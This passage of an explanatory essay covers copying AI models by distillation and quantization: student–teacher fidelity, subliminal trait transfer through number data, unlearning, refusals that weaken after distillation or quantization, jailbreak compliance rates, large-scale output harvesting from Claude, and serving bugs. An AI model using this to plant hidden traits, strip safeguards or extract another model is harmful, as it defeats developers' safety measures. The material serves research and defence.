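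A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The open Pythia language models choose each token from 50,304 candidates, so a Pythia teacher's full output at each step is a list of 50,304 probabilities. If you have only the teacher's text, you get one token per step instead of the list. You can still train the student to make that text likely by minimizing the loss −ln P_student(text).

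In the cat example, a sample from the teacher at temperature 1 would be cat 87 percent of the time and dog about once in 63 samples. Averaged over enough samples, training on the teacher's text has the same target as matching its probabilities at temperature 1, but it takes many more examples. Someone who uses a model through a chat service usually has only the text.

The engineer has to decide whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. If the teacher writes all of it, the student is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. The trained network that Oláh and colleagues used in place of a neuron had the same problem, and did much worse once it had to run on its own predictions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token, so the student gets corrections for the mistakes it makes.

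Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared three ways of distilling language models. One trained the student on the teacher's text, and the other two used the teacher's probabilities, one of them partly on-policy. On mathematics and commonsense questions, the three methods did about equally well on average. On instruction-following tasks, both methods that used probabilities beat ordinary training on correct answers, but training on the teacher's text didn't.

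### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues mostly studied image classifiers, and they often gave the student the same design as the teacher. Such a student could in principle match its teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights. In their main experiments they also left the correct labels out of the loss, so the students learned only from the teacher.

This worked on an easy task. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, so it classified about 85 percent of test digits correctly. After distillation on up to several hundred thousand other images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99 percent of test digits, including ones the teacher got wrong.

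Distillation did not produce a close copy of ResNet-56, a larger network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Agreement between student and teacher stayed below 80 percent even with many computer-generated pictures added to the distillation data. With few pictures, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding more raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. A perfect copy can't outperform its original, so the student did better in this experiment only because the distillation had partly failed.

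When the teacher is much better than the student could become on its own, a student that agrees with it more can also be more accurate. Stanton and colleagues averaged the probabilities of three ResNet-56 networks and distilled the group into one network. The student's accuracy rose slightly with its agreement with the group. With a group of five, the highest agreement they reached across many settings was 86 percent.

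Even 86 percent agreement overstates how much the student learned from its particular teacher, because two accurate networks agree on most pictures by both being right. If one network is right 75 percent of the time and another 95 percent, they must agree on at least 70 percent of the pictures, however they were trained. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how well students trained on a different teacher agreed with the first one. These students often agreed with it nearly as well as its own students did.

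### Why the match falls short

Stanton and colleagues ruled out capacity as the main problem, because students with the same design as their teachers also failed to match them, and making the student larger hardly helped. The mismatch also appeared with another network design, with a much larger image collection, and with film reviews that the network had to sort into positive and negative.

To test whether the students needed more or different data, Stanton and colleagues tried rotating pictures, changing their colors and blending pairs of them. The best of these methods reached the 86 percent already mentioned, but flipping and cropping alone, with the temperature set to 4, got 84.5 percent. The researchers also trained the teacher on half of the training pictures and distilled on the other half, so that the student saw pictures new to the teacher. That raised agreement a little but lowered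 accuracy.

The researchers concluded that training doesn't find the weights that would make the student match the teacher. With enough added pictures, students failed to match the teacher even on the pictures they trained on, agreeing on only 60 percent of them in the worst case. In a simpler test with a 20-layer network, a student agreed with its teacher on 79 percent of the training pictures after 300 passes through the data and 83 percent after 5,000.

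They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

θ_student = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

With λ at 0.25 or less, the trained student matched the teacher poorly. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100 percent. So the student had the capacity for a perfect copy, but training found it only when the student started close to the teacher's trained weights. Starting from the teacher's own initial random weights made no difference. Test agreement was 77.1 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for students that started from other random weights.

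### Small datasets and language models

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained the teacher on the full dataset and varied how much of it the student got. The results below are for CIFAR-100. Label smoothing is a control in which the training labels give every wrong answer the same small probability.

| Share of the training data | Accuracy with correct labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
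|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 points | +9.8 points |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Soft labels alone give almost no gain, so the benefit seems to come from the information about wrong answers in the teacher's probabilities. Using only the teacher's top answers also lost much of the benefit. Most earlier work had compared the two methods on the full training set, where the gain is small and easily confused with the effect of label smoothing.

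Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that the gain from distillation rises with agreement, which they present as a revision of Stanton and colleagues' conclusion. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Stanton and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy diverge mostly when teacher and student are equally good, and they found the same positive relationship when the teacher was stronger. A student with a tenth of the data is closer to the second case, because it has a lot to learn from its teacher. Some of the correlation is also automatic, because a student that gets more answers right will agree more often with an accurate teacher, whatever made it improve.

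No student in either study fully matched its teacher, and sometimes the mismatch helped. In one of Lanzillotta and colleagues' tests, the teacher identified the car model correctly in 55 percent of pictures, and a student trained on its outputs did so in 74 percent. The two must have disagreed on at least 19 percent of the pictures.

Ramesh and colleagues studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 19 tasks. Distillation helped the smallest model most, by about 10 percent on mathematics, and the largest by only 0.2 percent. Agreement with the teacher reached 94.5 percent on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. But students that did better on MultiArith tended to agree with the teacher less (a rank correlation of −0.63, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation was also negative on most of the other mathematics tasks, but too weak to be statistically significant.

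They also compared the written reasoning of student and teacher by counting the short sequences of words the two had in common. This overlap had almost no relationship with performance on most tasks. Counting shared words is a crude measure, since the same steps can be worded differently, but a measure based on similarity of meaning ranked the models almost identically. The students had learned to produce the answers without necessarily learning the teacher's reasoning.

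The best temperature also differs between vision and language. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that higher temperatures helped image classifiers. For language models, Ramesh and colleagues found that 2 was best and that 5 could work very badly, with one student's score on the mathematics tasks falling to 8.3 percent. The large vocabulary of language models probably explains the difference. Suppose one token has a logit of 20 and 50,000 others have 0. At temperature 1, the first token gets over 99.9 percent of the probability. At temperature 5, it gets 0.1 percent, so the student is trained mostly to match the teacher's probabilities for 50,000 irrelevant tokens.

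### Traits that nobody meant to copy

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a preference from data that has nothing to do with it. They named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct the teacher to love cats and to think about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
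3. Throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. Train the student on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Nief and colleagues quote one reply as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting as the same model. A toy network with two weights, u and v, shows how it could happen. Both weights start at 0. The network's tendency to write a certain number is u + v, and its preference for cats is u. Raising u to 1 produces a teacher that prefers cats, and also raises its tendency to write that number to 1. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers has to raise u + v from 0 to 1. Training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student's preference for cats becomes half as strong as the teacher's. In a student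 with a different starting point, the preference for cats might depend on a third weight that has no effect on numbers, and then it would not carry over.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this much more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small Pythia models, some of which differed in their random starting weights or the order of their training text. For each case, they trained thousands of students on a biased teacher's numbers and counted how many developed a stronger preference than all of the control students, which were trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

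| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

By chance, at most about 2 to 4 percent of students would have beaten every control, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, though having one makes it far larger. The last column makes the weaker cases look stronger than they are, because it leaves out the students that showed no clear effect. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training, which made the students worse at language.

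When the student trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, in Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same one. One reason is that the teacher's likely next tokens included animals even though the training text didn't. Names and words related to the favored animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When Tang and colleagues removed the names of ten animals from the loss, transfer dropped sharply, although it didn't disappear when teacher and student were the same model. Filtering the text is therefore not enough to prevent transfer if the student also gets the probabilities.

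Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They used LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. In a model with 7 billion weights, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and both vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. They trained a rank-32 student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, and every training example included the model's standard opening line ("You are Qwen..."). Wolves then appeared in 50 percent of the student's answers when that line was present and in 13 percent when it was absent, compared with 9 percent before training.

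Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when they trained all the weights, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper goes too far. Tang's models were much smaller and had no chat training, and the simplest training method worked only when each step changed the weights much more than usual. The larger models might also show the effect with other settings. The finding about opening instructions is probably more useful for checking a student, because a test without the instruction used in training could miss the trait.

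A student can pick up a topic from its teacher without the teacher's attitude toward it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues used some teachers instructed to love cats and others instructed to hate them. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-haters named cats in 39 percent of their answers, compared with 42 percent for students of the cat-lovers and 8 percent for the original model. The attitude did make a difference for the color crimson. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favorite 65 percent of the time, and students of teachers that hated it only 3 percent. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often pick up related traits too, such as a liking for colors similar to the teacher's favorite.

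Amjith and colleagues then used the students to process written prompts for an image generator. When asked for "My favorite cute creature", the generator drew cats about 9 percentage points more often with a cat student than with the original model, although the students had trained only on numbers. The researchers could also identify the trait of nearly every student from the change in its weights, including traits that never appeared in the pictures. Someone who can see only a student's outputs can't use this method.

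### Abilities that stay behind

A student can also miss an ability that the teacher has but that doesn't appear in its outputs. Developers sometimes want to remove an ability from a finished model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The methods for this, called unlearning, tend to hide the ability instead of deleting it, and a few rounds of further training bring it back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this on small language models. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, which they call the oracle, on English only. They then distilled the oracle into two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly on both Korean and English text.

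After that, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual quickly relearned Korean, while the student with the random start learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Before this training, the two students' outputs had been nearly identical, so it would have been very hard to tell them apart with a black-box test.

In practice a developer has no oracle, because making one means training a new model on filtered data. So Lee and colleagues also took bilingual models, suppressed their Korean with three standard unlearning methods and distilled the resulting models into students with random weights. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than the models they came from. Distillation also slowed relearning for models that had learned arithmetic and then unlearned multiplication and division, though the benefit was smaller when the unlearning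 had gone badly. One of the three methods had also damaged the model's addition and subtraction.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues made a copy of the suppressed model, shrank its weights, added random noise and distilled the suppressed model into this damaged copy. More damage made the ability harder to relearn, but the distillation took longer. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model that had never had the ability, and it took 60 to 80 percent of the computing needed to train such a model.

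Stanton and colleagues had also changed the student's starting weights, but for the opposite purpose. They moved the weights toward the teacher's to get a closer match, while Lee and colleagues moved them away to remove what doesn't show in the matched outputs. Both found that matching outputs leaves much of the student undetermined, and that the starting weights determine much of what remains. This also fits subliminal learning, in which a student that starts as a copy of the teacher's base model tends to inherit more than the training data contains. However, the experiments that show this pattern most clearly used small models, and Tang and colleagues' on-policy results are an exception.

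### Refusals and other safety behavior

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. Whether a student learns to refuse them too depends mainly on the inputs used for distillation. If a distiller collects a million answers to harmless programming questions, the data contains no refusals of dangerous requests, so the loss is the same whether the student would refuse such a request or answer it. The distiller may also remove any refusals that appear, since they are useless for teaching programming.

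The related abilities can still transfer. A student that becomes good at finding bugs in programs also becomes better at finding security holes, even if its training data never mentions an attack. It is therefore plausible that safeguards are easier to lose than abilities, since refusing is a narrow habit that appears on a small set of inputs, while programming skill appears almost everywhere. But subliminal learning shows that narrow traits sometimes transfer through unrelated data, so a refusal habit may not be lost. A developer distilling its own model can include dangerous requests among the inputs, with the teacher's refusals as the target, and measure whether the student refuses them.

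Distillation has the same limits as high-level emulation, because both copy a system's visible behavior on the inputs that someone tried. An emulator that replaces the Nintendo 64's standard microcode with native code can run hundreds of games and then garble the graphics of a game whose studio wrote its own microcode. But the emulator's author has to understand what the microcode is for and often knows which games it doesn't cover, while someone distilling a network doesn't need to know how the teacher works or what it would do on other inputs. A student's failures can also be harder to notice than a garbled screen, because the student will usually answer fluently even when its training didn't cover the question.

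### Copying through a public service

In 2026, AI companies and the US government published several accounts of distillation by competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Over 13 million of the exchanges came from MiniMax, which concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes before its final answer.

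In September, a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It said the companies had taken billions of tokens since late 2024 from Claude and its American rivals GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, distillation lets such companies develop models much faster and more cheaply, and is the core of their strategy.

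Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the safeguards as restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. A distiller who gets only Claude's final answers can still train a student on them, but the training data won't show how Claude reached them.

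These figures measure how much the distillers took, but not how much their models learned from it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, although it can count the traffic on its own service better than any outsider can.

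In February, Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they copy. In October, it argued that companies had released such models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. Its example was Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, which it accused of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. The February statement is a prediction, and a reasonable one given how refusals depend on the inputs. The October statement is about finished products, which also reflect whatever safety training the companies added or left out. Testing only the finished product can't show whether a model lacks safeguards because they didn't survive distillation or because its makers never tried to add any.

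These companies probably weren't aiming for high agreement with Claude either, because a company that wants a good programming model gains nothing when its student repeats Claude's mistakes. To find out how much of Claude's behavior such a model copied, someone could ask both models the same questions and check whether they agree more often than Claude does with an equally good model that wasn't distilled from it.

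## Running the same weights with less precision or different software

A distilled student learns its own weights, but many copies of a neural network keep the original's. Someone may round a model's weights to save memory and run it on a laptop, and a company that hosts a model may load the unchanged weights into its own software. Either copy does nearly the same arithmetic as the original, so its outputs are usually nearly the same. But one changed word can change everything the model writes after it, and mistakes in the surrounding software can do more damage than rounding.

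### Rounding a sum and rounding a weight

Computers do most neural-network arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. It then stores 2,340 + 12.3 = 2,352.3 as 2,350, and the result of a longer sum depends on the order of addition:

(2,340 + 12.3) − 2,340 = 2,350 − 2,340 = 10

(2,340 − 2,340) + 12.3 = 0 + 12.3 = 12.3

Language models commonly run at least partly in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant digits. A large model does billions of additions for each token it generates.

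Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits still. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. In a common method, the software divides the weights into groups of 64, spaces 16 values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest one. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, so that the 16 values are 0.05 apart, and one of the weights is 0.137:

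1. Count the steps from the bottom: (0.137 + 0.30) / 0.05 = 8.74.
2. Round to 9 and store it in four bits, as 1001.
3. When the model runs, convert it back: −0.30 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.15.

The weight is now almost 10 percent too large. With 8 bits there would be 256 possible values, and the weight would come back as 0.138. Each group also stores its lowest value and step size, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 16 in the original. More careful methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model to work out which rounding errors do the most harm.

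### How small differences compound

Rounding shifts the model's logits slightly, so the top token changes only if the two leading tokens had close logits. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found that bf16 is so coarse that the two leading tokens had identical logits in about 1 percent of steps for a typical model and text. In those steps, a tiny change in the arithmetic can decide which one the model writes.

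If each token matches the original's with probability p, and the matches are independent, a whole answer of n tokens matches with probability pⁿ. For 500 tokens, that is about 0.7 percent when p = 0.99 and 61 percent when p = 0.999. For 5,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a model that reasons before it answers, it is about 0.7 percent even when p = 0.999. These figures are rough because real differences cluster where the most likely tokens have similar probabilities.

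The total variation distance between the token probabilities of a model and its copy is a good estimate of how often the top token changes. Felicio compared 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals, giving both the same text at every step. The share of top tokens that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so a distance of 0.01 means that about one token in a hundred changes. Most reports instead give the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the loss used in distillation at temperature 1, which is less reliable for comparing results on different models and texts. In 11 percent of such comparisons, the copy that changed more tokens had the lower divergence, while the same error occurred in 1 percent with total variation.

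A copy's reply can be worded differently without being worse. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the original model nearly chose the other one. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 8-bit versions on replies of up to 128 tokens. Only 8, 35 and 7 percent of the replies matched word for word, but the share of harmful replies stayed about the same.

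Identical text does matter for some uses. In one form of training, a model writes answers and learns from the ones that score well. The software that writes the answers often rounds differently from the software that trains the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a training run in which the model's scores collapsed partway through because of this mismatch. Training went smoothly when both programs used identical arithmetic, or when a mathematical correction was applied for the difference.

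### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature 0, a model always writes its most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

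Thinking Machines Lab showed that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit. The calculations a language model uses to write text are all repeatable in this way. The variation in output therefore isn't caused by the GPU's many cores finishing, and so adding numbers, in an unpredictable order, which was the usual explanation.

A user can get different answers to the same request because the server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The software decides how to divide long sums among the cores partly by the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Dividing a sum differently changes the order of addition. The server always gives the same outputs for the same inputs if everyone's requests count as inputs, but each user sees only their own request, so to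 them the answers vary.

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab made the software divide every sum in the same way regardless of the load. For example, it always cuts a sum over 1,000 items into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fix made the software slower, though the lab hadn't put much effort into speed. On a smaller model with 8 billion weights, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, another program for serving models, have since built on this work.

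The fix makes answers repeatable only within a single setup. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change the answers, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of thought. It is therefore worth checking how often the original gives the same answer twice before attributing different answers to a flaw in the copy.

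### What average scores hide

Until 2024, developers mostly judged a quantized model by whether its test scores stayed close to the original model's. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with their quantized versions. Accuracy usually changed by 2 points or less, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

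It seems odd that the two kinds of flip should cancel out, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model is usually less sure of its wrong answers, so rounding changes them more often. In one 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model, 5.0 percent of the right answers changed and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose the original got 650 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right, and half of the changed wrong answers landed on the right option (both figures are invented):

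- Of the 650 right answers, about 33 become wrong.
- Of the 350 wrong answers, about 46 change, and 23 of those become right.
- The new score is 650 − 33 + 23 = 640.

The score drops by one point, but 56 answers flip. Counting flips is close to counting the answers on which a student and its teacher disagree, except that Dutta and colleagues don't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

Even a good recipe for reducing precision can change a model's decisions. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), 8-bit versions of image classifiers that kept their accuracy still changed 2.4 to 4.1 percent of their decisions. Two 8-bit versions made with the same recipe but different sample pictures disagreed about as often. Many of the changes therefore reflect the choice of sample pictures.

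A model can also keep nearly the same score while working differently. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave programming problems to models that could run their code and revise it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded in 27 of 345 attempts at full precision and 25 after 4-bit quantization with AWQ. The full-precision model solved 17 of its 27 without running any code first, while the quantized model had to run and revise its program for all 25. This makes little difference to a user who only wants the program, apart from the extra computing, but it would matter wherever the model can't run code.

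### Errors in long tasks

Models that work through many steps have more chances both to make mistakes and to recover from them. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer and make tool calls. These are fixed-format requests for another program to do something, such as look up an account. Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7 percent of telephone-company tasks at full precision and 65.4 percent at 4 bits, but the share of its calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent.

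The test allowed an agent up to ten failed calls per task, and the agent usually recovered from each one, so the extra failures barely affected the score. When Jang and colleagues counted only tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

Quantization seems to have amplified an existing weakness. Only 0.18 percent of the 4-bit version's calls to missing tools named a tool that the original had never tried to call. Most models that rarely made this mistake at full precision, such as Qwen-3.6, weren't affected, although the rate for the older Qwen-3.5-27B rose from 0.26 to 1.21 percent. A high initial rate didn't guarantee a large increase, as another Gemma model's rate rose only from 19.3 to 23.1 percent. At 8 bits, the error rate on telephone tasks didn't rise noticeably for any model.

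The effect of quantization on long reasoning depends heavily on the number of bits and the size of the model. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found that 4-bit weights and other mild quantization mostly preserved accuracy. But quantizing a model with 1.5 billion weights to 3 bits with AWQ cut its score on 500 mathematics problems from 85.6 to 47.0 percent and made its reasoning 4.5 times as long. A related model with 14 billion weights lost about 4 percent accuracy on average.

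The small model made 72 errors at full precision and 265 at 3 bits. In 19 of the first group and 139 of the second, it had reached the right answer at some point in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Such cases account for 120 of the 193 extra errors. Lotfi and colleagues compared the two versions' probabilities token by token and found the largest differences where the original's next token was already uncertain. Words such as "Wait" and "But", which start a new line of thought, tend to appear at those points. Making about 50 such words slightly less likely, without retraining, removed up to 58 percent of these errors at 3 bits.

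The scoring can even reverse the result. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a Llama model recover when a tool temporarily fails. This is what happened with one of the prompts:

| Tasks that count | Better version |
|---|---|
| For each version, the tasks it can do when nothing fails | 4-bit, by 17.5 points |
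| The same tasks for both versions | Neither |
| All tasks, from start to finish | 8-bit, by 28.3 points |

The first method probably favors the 4-bit version because it leaves out tasks that this version can't do at all. A user choosing between the two versions needs the last row.

### Refusals after quantization

Developers usually test safety on the full-precision model, but many people run a quantized copy that someone else made. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with at most about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers held up or improved, so a quality test alone would have missed that the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. None of the versions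 with about 5 bits per weight or more had this problem.

Quantization doesn't always weaken refusals, though. Kaya tested Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The model complied with 45.0 percent of them at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its judgment hadn't improved. Kadadekar found that the same model's refusal rate fell after quantization, by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. The prompts and rounding methods differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that "4-bit" is too vague a description to predict what happens to refusals.

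Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The rounding error is the difference between each rounded weight and the original, so Kaya could alter the errors and add them back to the original weights. Shuffling the errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, changed the refusal rate by a few points in either direction, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the effect. Adding only half the real error made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often, although the usual measure of text quality hardly changed.

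The shift therefore came from the particular errors this rounding method made in this model. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M from the program llama.cpp, caused no shift in either of the two models where Kaya had found one. Each quantized version needs its own comparison with the original, and a comparison with an 8-bit version helps show how much the labels change by chance. Even at 8 bits, the judged label changed for 3 to 10 percent of prompts, while the overall rate didn't change significantly. All these experiments used small models, so the size of the effect is less certain in the much larger models that companies serve.

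### Three bugs at Anthropic

Bugs in the surrounding software can also make the same weights behave differently. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic runs the models on three kinds of chip (NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and each needs its own version of the software. The company traced the complaints to three bugs (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

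| Low-level detail | What happened | Test that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Which server handles a request | A routing error related to the context window (the amount of text a model can take in) affected up to 16 percent of one model's requests in the worst hour | Send fixed prompts through the public service and compare the answers by server |
| Settings on the TPU servers | A wrong setting corrupted the output of three models for between four days and just over a week | Have a reference copy read the output and flag tokens it considers nearly impossible |
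| How the software finds the most likely tokens | A compiler bug affected a fast, approximate search in one model for almost two weeks | Compare the search with an exact one on the same logits |

Users were the first to notice the problem. According to Anthropic's notice about the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug began affecting a small share of requests on August 5 and became more common on August 29. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. Because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, the reports didn't point to a single cause.

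Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because, in the company's words, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). Jang and colleagues found the same effect in the customer-service agents, whose final scores did not show the extra failures. Engineers also had trouble reproducing the bugs because Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations they could read.

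Fixing the arithmetic and the servers doesn't prevent problems in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a new round of complaints to three changes in that software. Anthropic had changed how much its programming tool, Claude Code, reasons by default, made a change to caching (storing earlier work for reuse) that dropped some of the model's earlier reasoning, and edited the standing instructions to make answers shorter. Customers who used the models directly through the programming interface (API) weren't affected, so finding the problems required testing Claude Code itself.

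### How other companies serve Kimi

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can sell access to them. Users soon reported that Kimi K2 behaved differently depending on the provider. Moonshot then released a test that sends each provider a fixed set of prompts and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

A developer ran this test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and describes the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Out of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and vLLM only 218. Rounding had nothing to do with it. The developer found three causes, all in how the software prepared the prompt or read the reply:

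- The prompt lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model just continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM had discarded the setting that adds the marker because Kimi's code didn't list it explicitly.
- If an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the list's programming notation ended up in the prompt.
- The program that reads tool calls expected their labels in one exact format and threw away valid calls with slightly different labels. Moonshot's own service avoids this by correcting the labels in earlier messages before the model sees them.

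Comparing the exact tokens that reach the model on the two systems would have exposed the first two problems before anyone ran a benchmark. The vLLM developer recommends this check for subtle errors.

After the fixes, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid tool calls, but also more than 300 invalid ones, some of them to tools that weren't available for the current request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer, which prevents the model from writing such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. Part of the behavior that users attributed to Kimi K2 therefore came from software that Moonshot hadn't published with the weights.

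Moonshot AI later extended its checks to other kinds of task. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the poor scores users reported came from wrong settings, such as the temperature, and that Moonshot found widespread differences from its own service when it tested various providers. The new set has six tests, one of which checks that the provider enforces the right settings. A five-minute test of reading text in pictures catches gross errors in image handling. A set of competition mathematics problems requires very long answers, which can reveal caching bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

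These checks assume that the provider is running the right model, which other tests try to establish. They also have to allow for some variation, because at Moonshot's recommended temperature of 1 the model chooses tokens at random, so even the official service's outputs vary. In the November 2025 results of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and its faster service made 1,984. The provider Fireworks made 1,703, all of them valid. Two services can make similar numbers of calls on different requests, so Moonshot also measures how often they call tools on the same requests, with a pass mark of 73 percent.

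Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in showing that its competitors serve the model badly, and it uses its own service as the standard for judging theirs. But it has published the code for most of the tests, so providers can check the results themselves.

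## Testing and wording a claim that two systems behave the same

Moonshot's check of other Kimi providers used fixed prompts, a reference system and a stated pass mark. Anyone with a finished copy can test it in much the same way:

1. Write down the inputs, the observer and the tolerance before running anything.
2. Run the original and the copy side by side on those inputs and compare what the observer would record.
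3. Search deliberately for other inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Report every disagreement, along with how many inputs you tried.

Testers have to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the copy meets. The inputs should also be new to whoever built the copy, unlike AccuracyCoin's tests, which emulator developers had already practiced on.

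### Looking for disagreements

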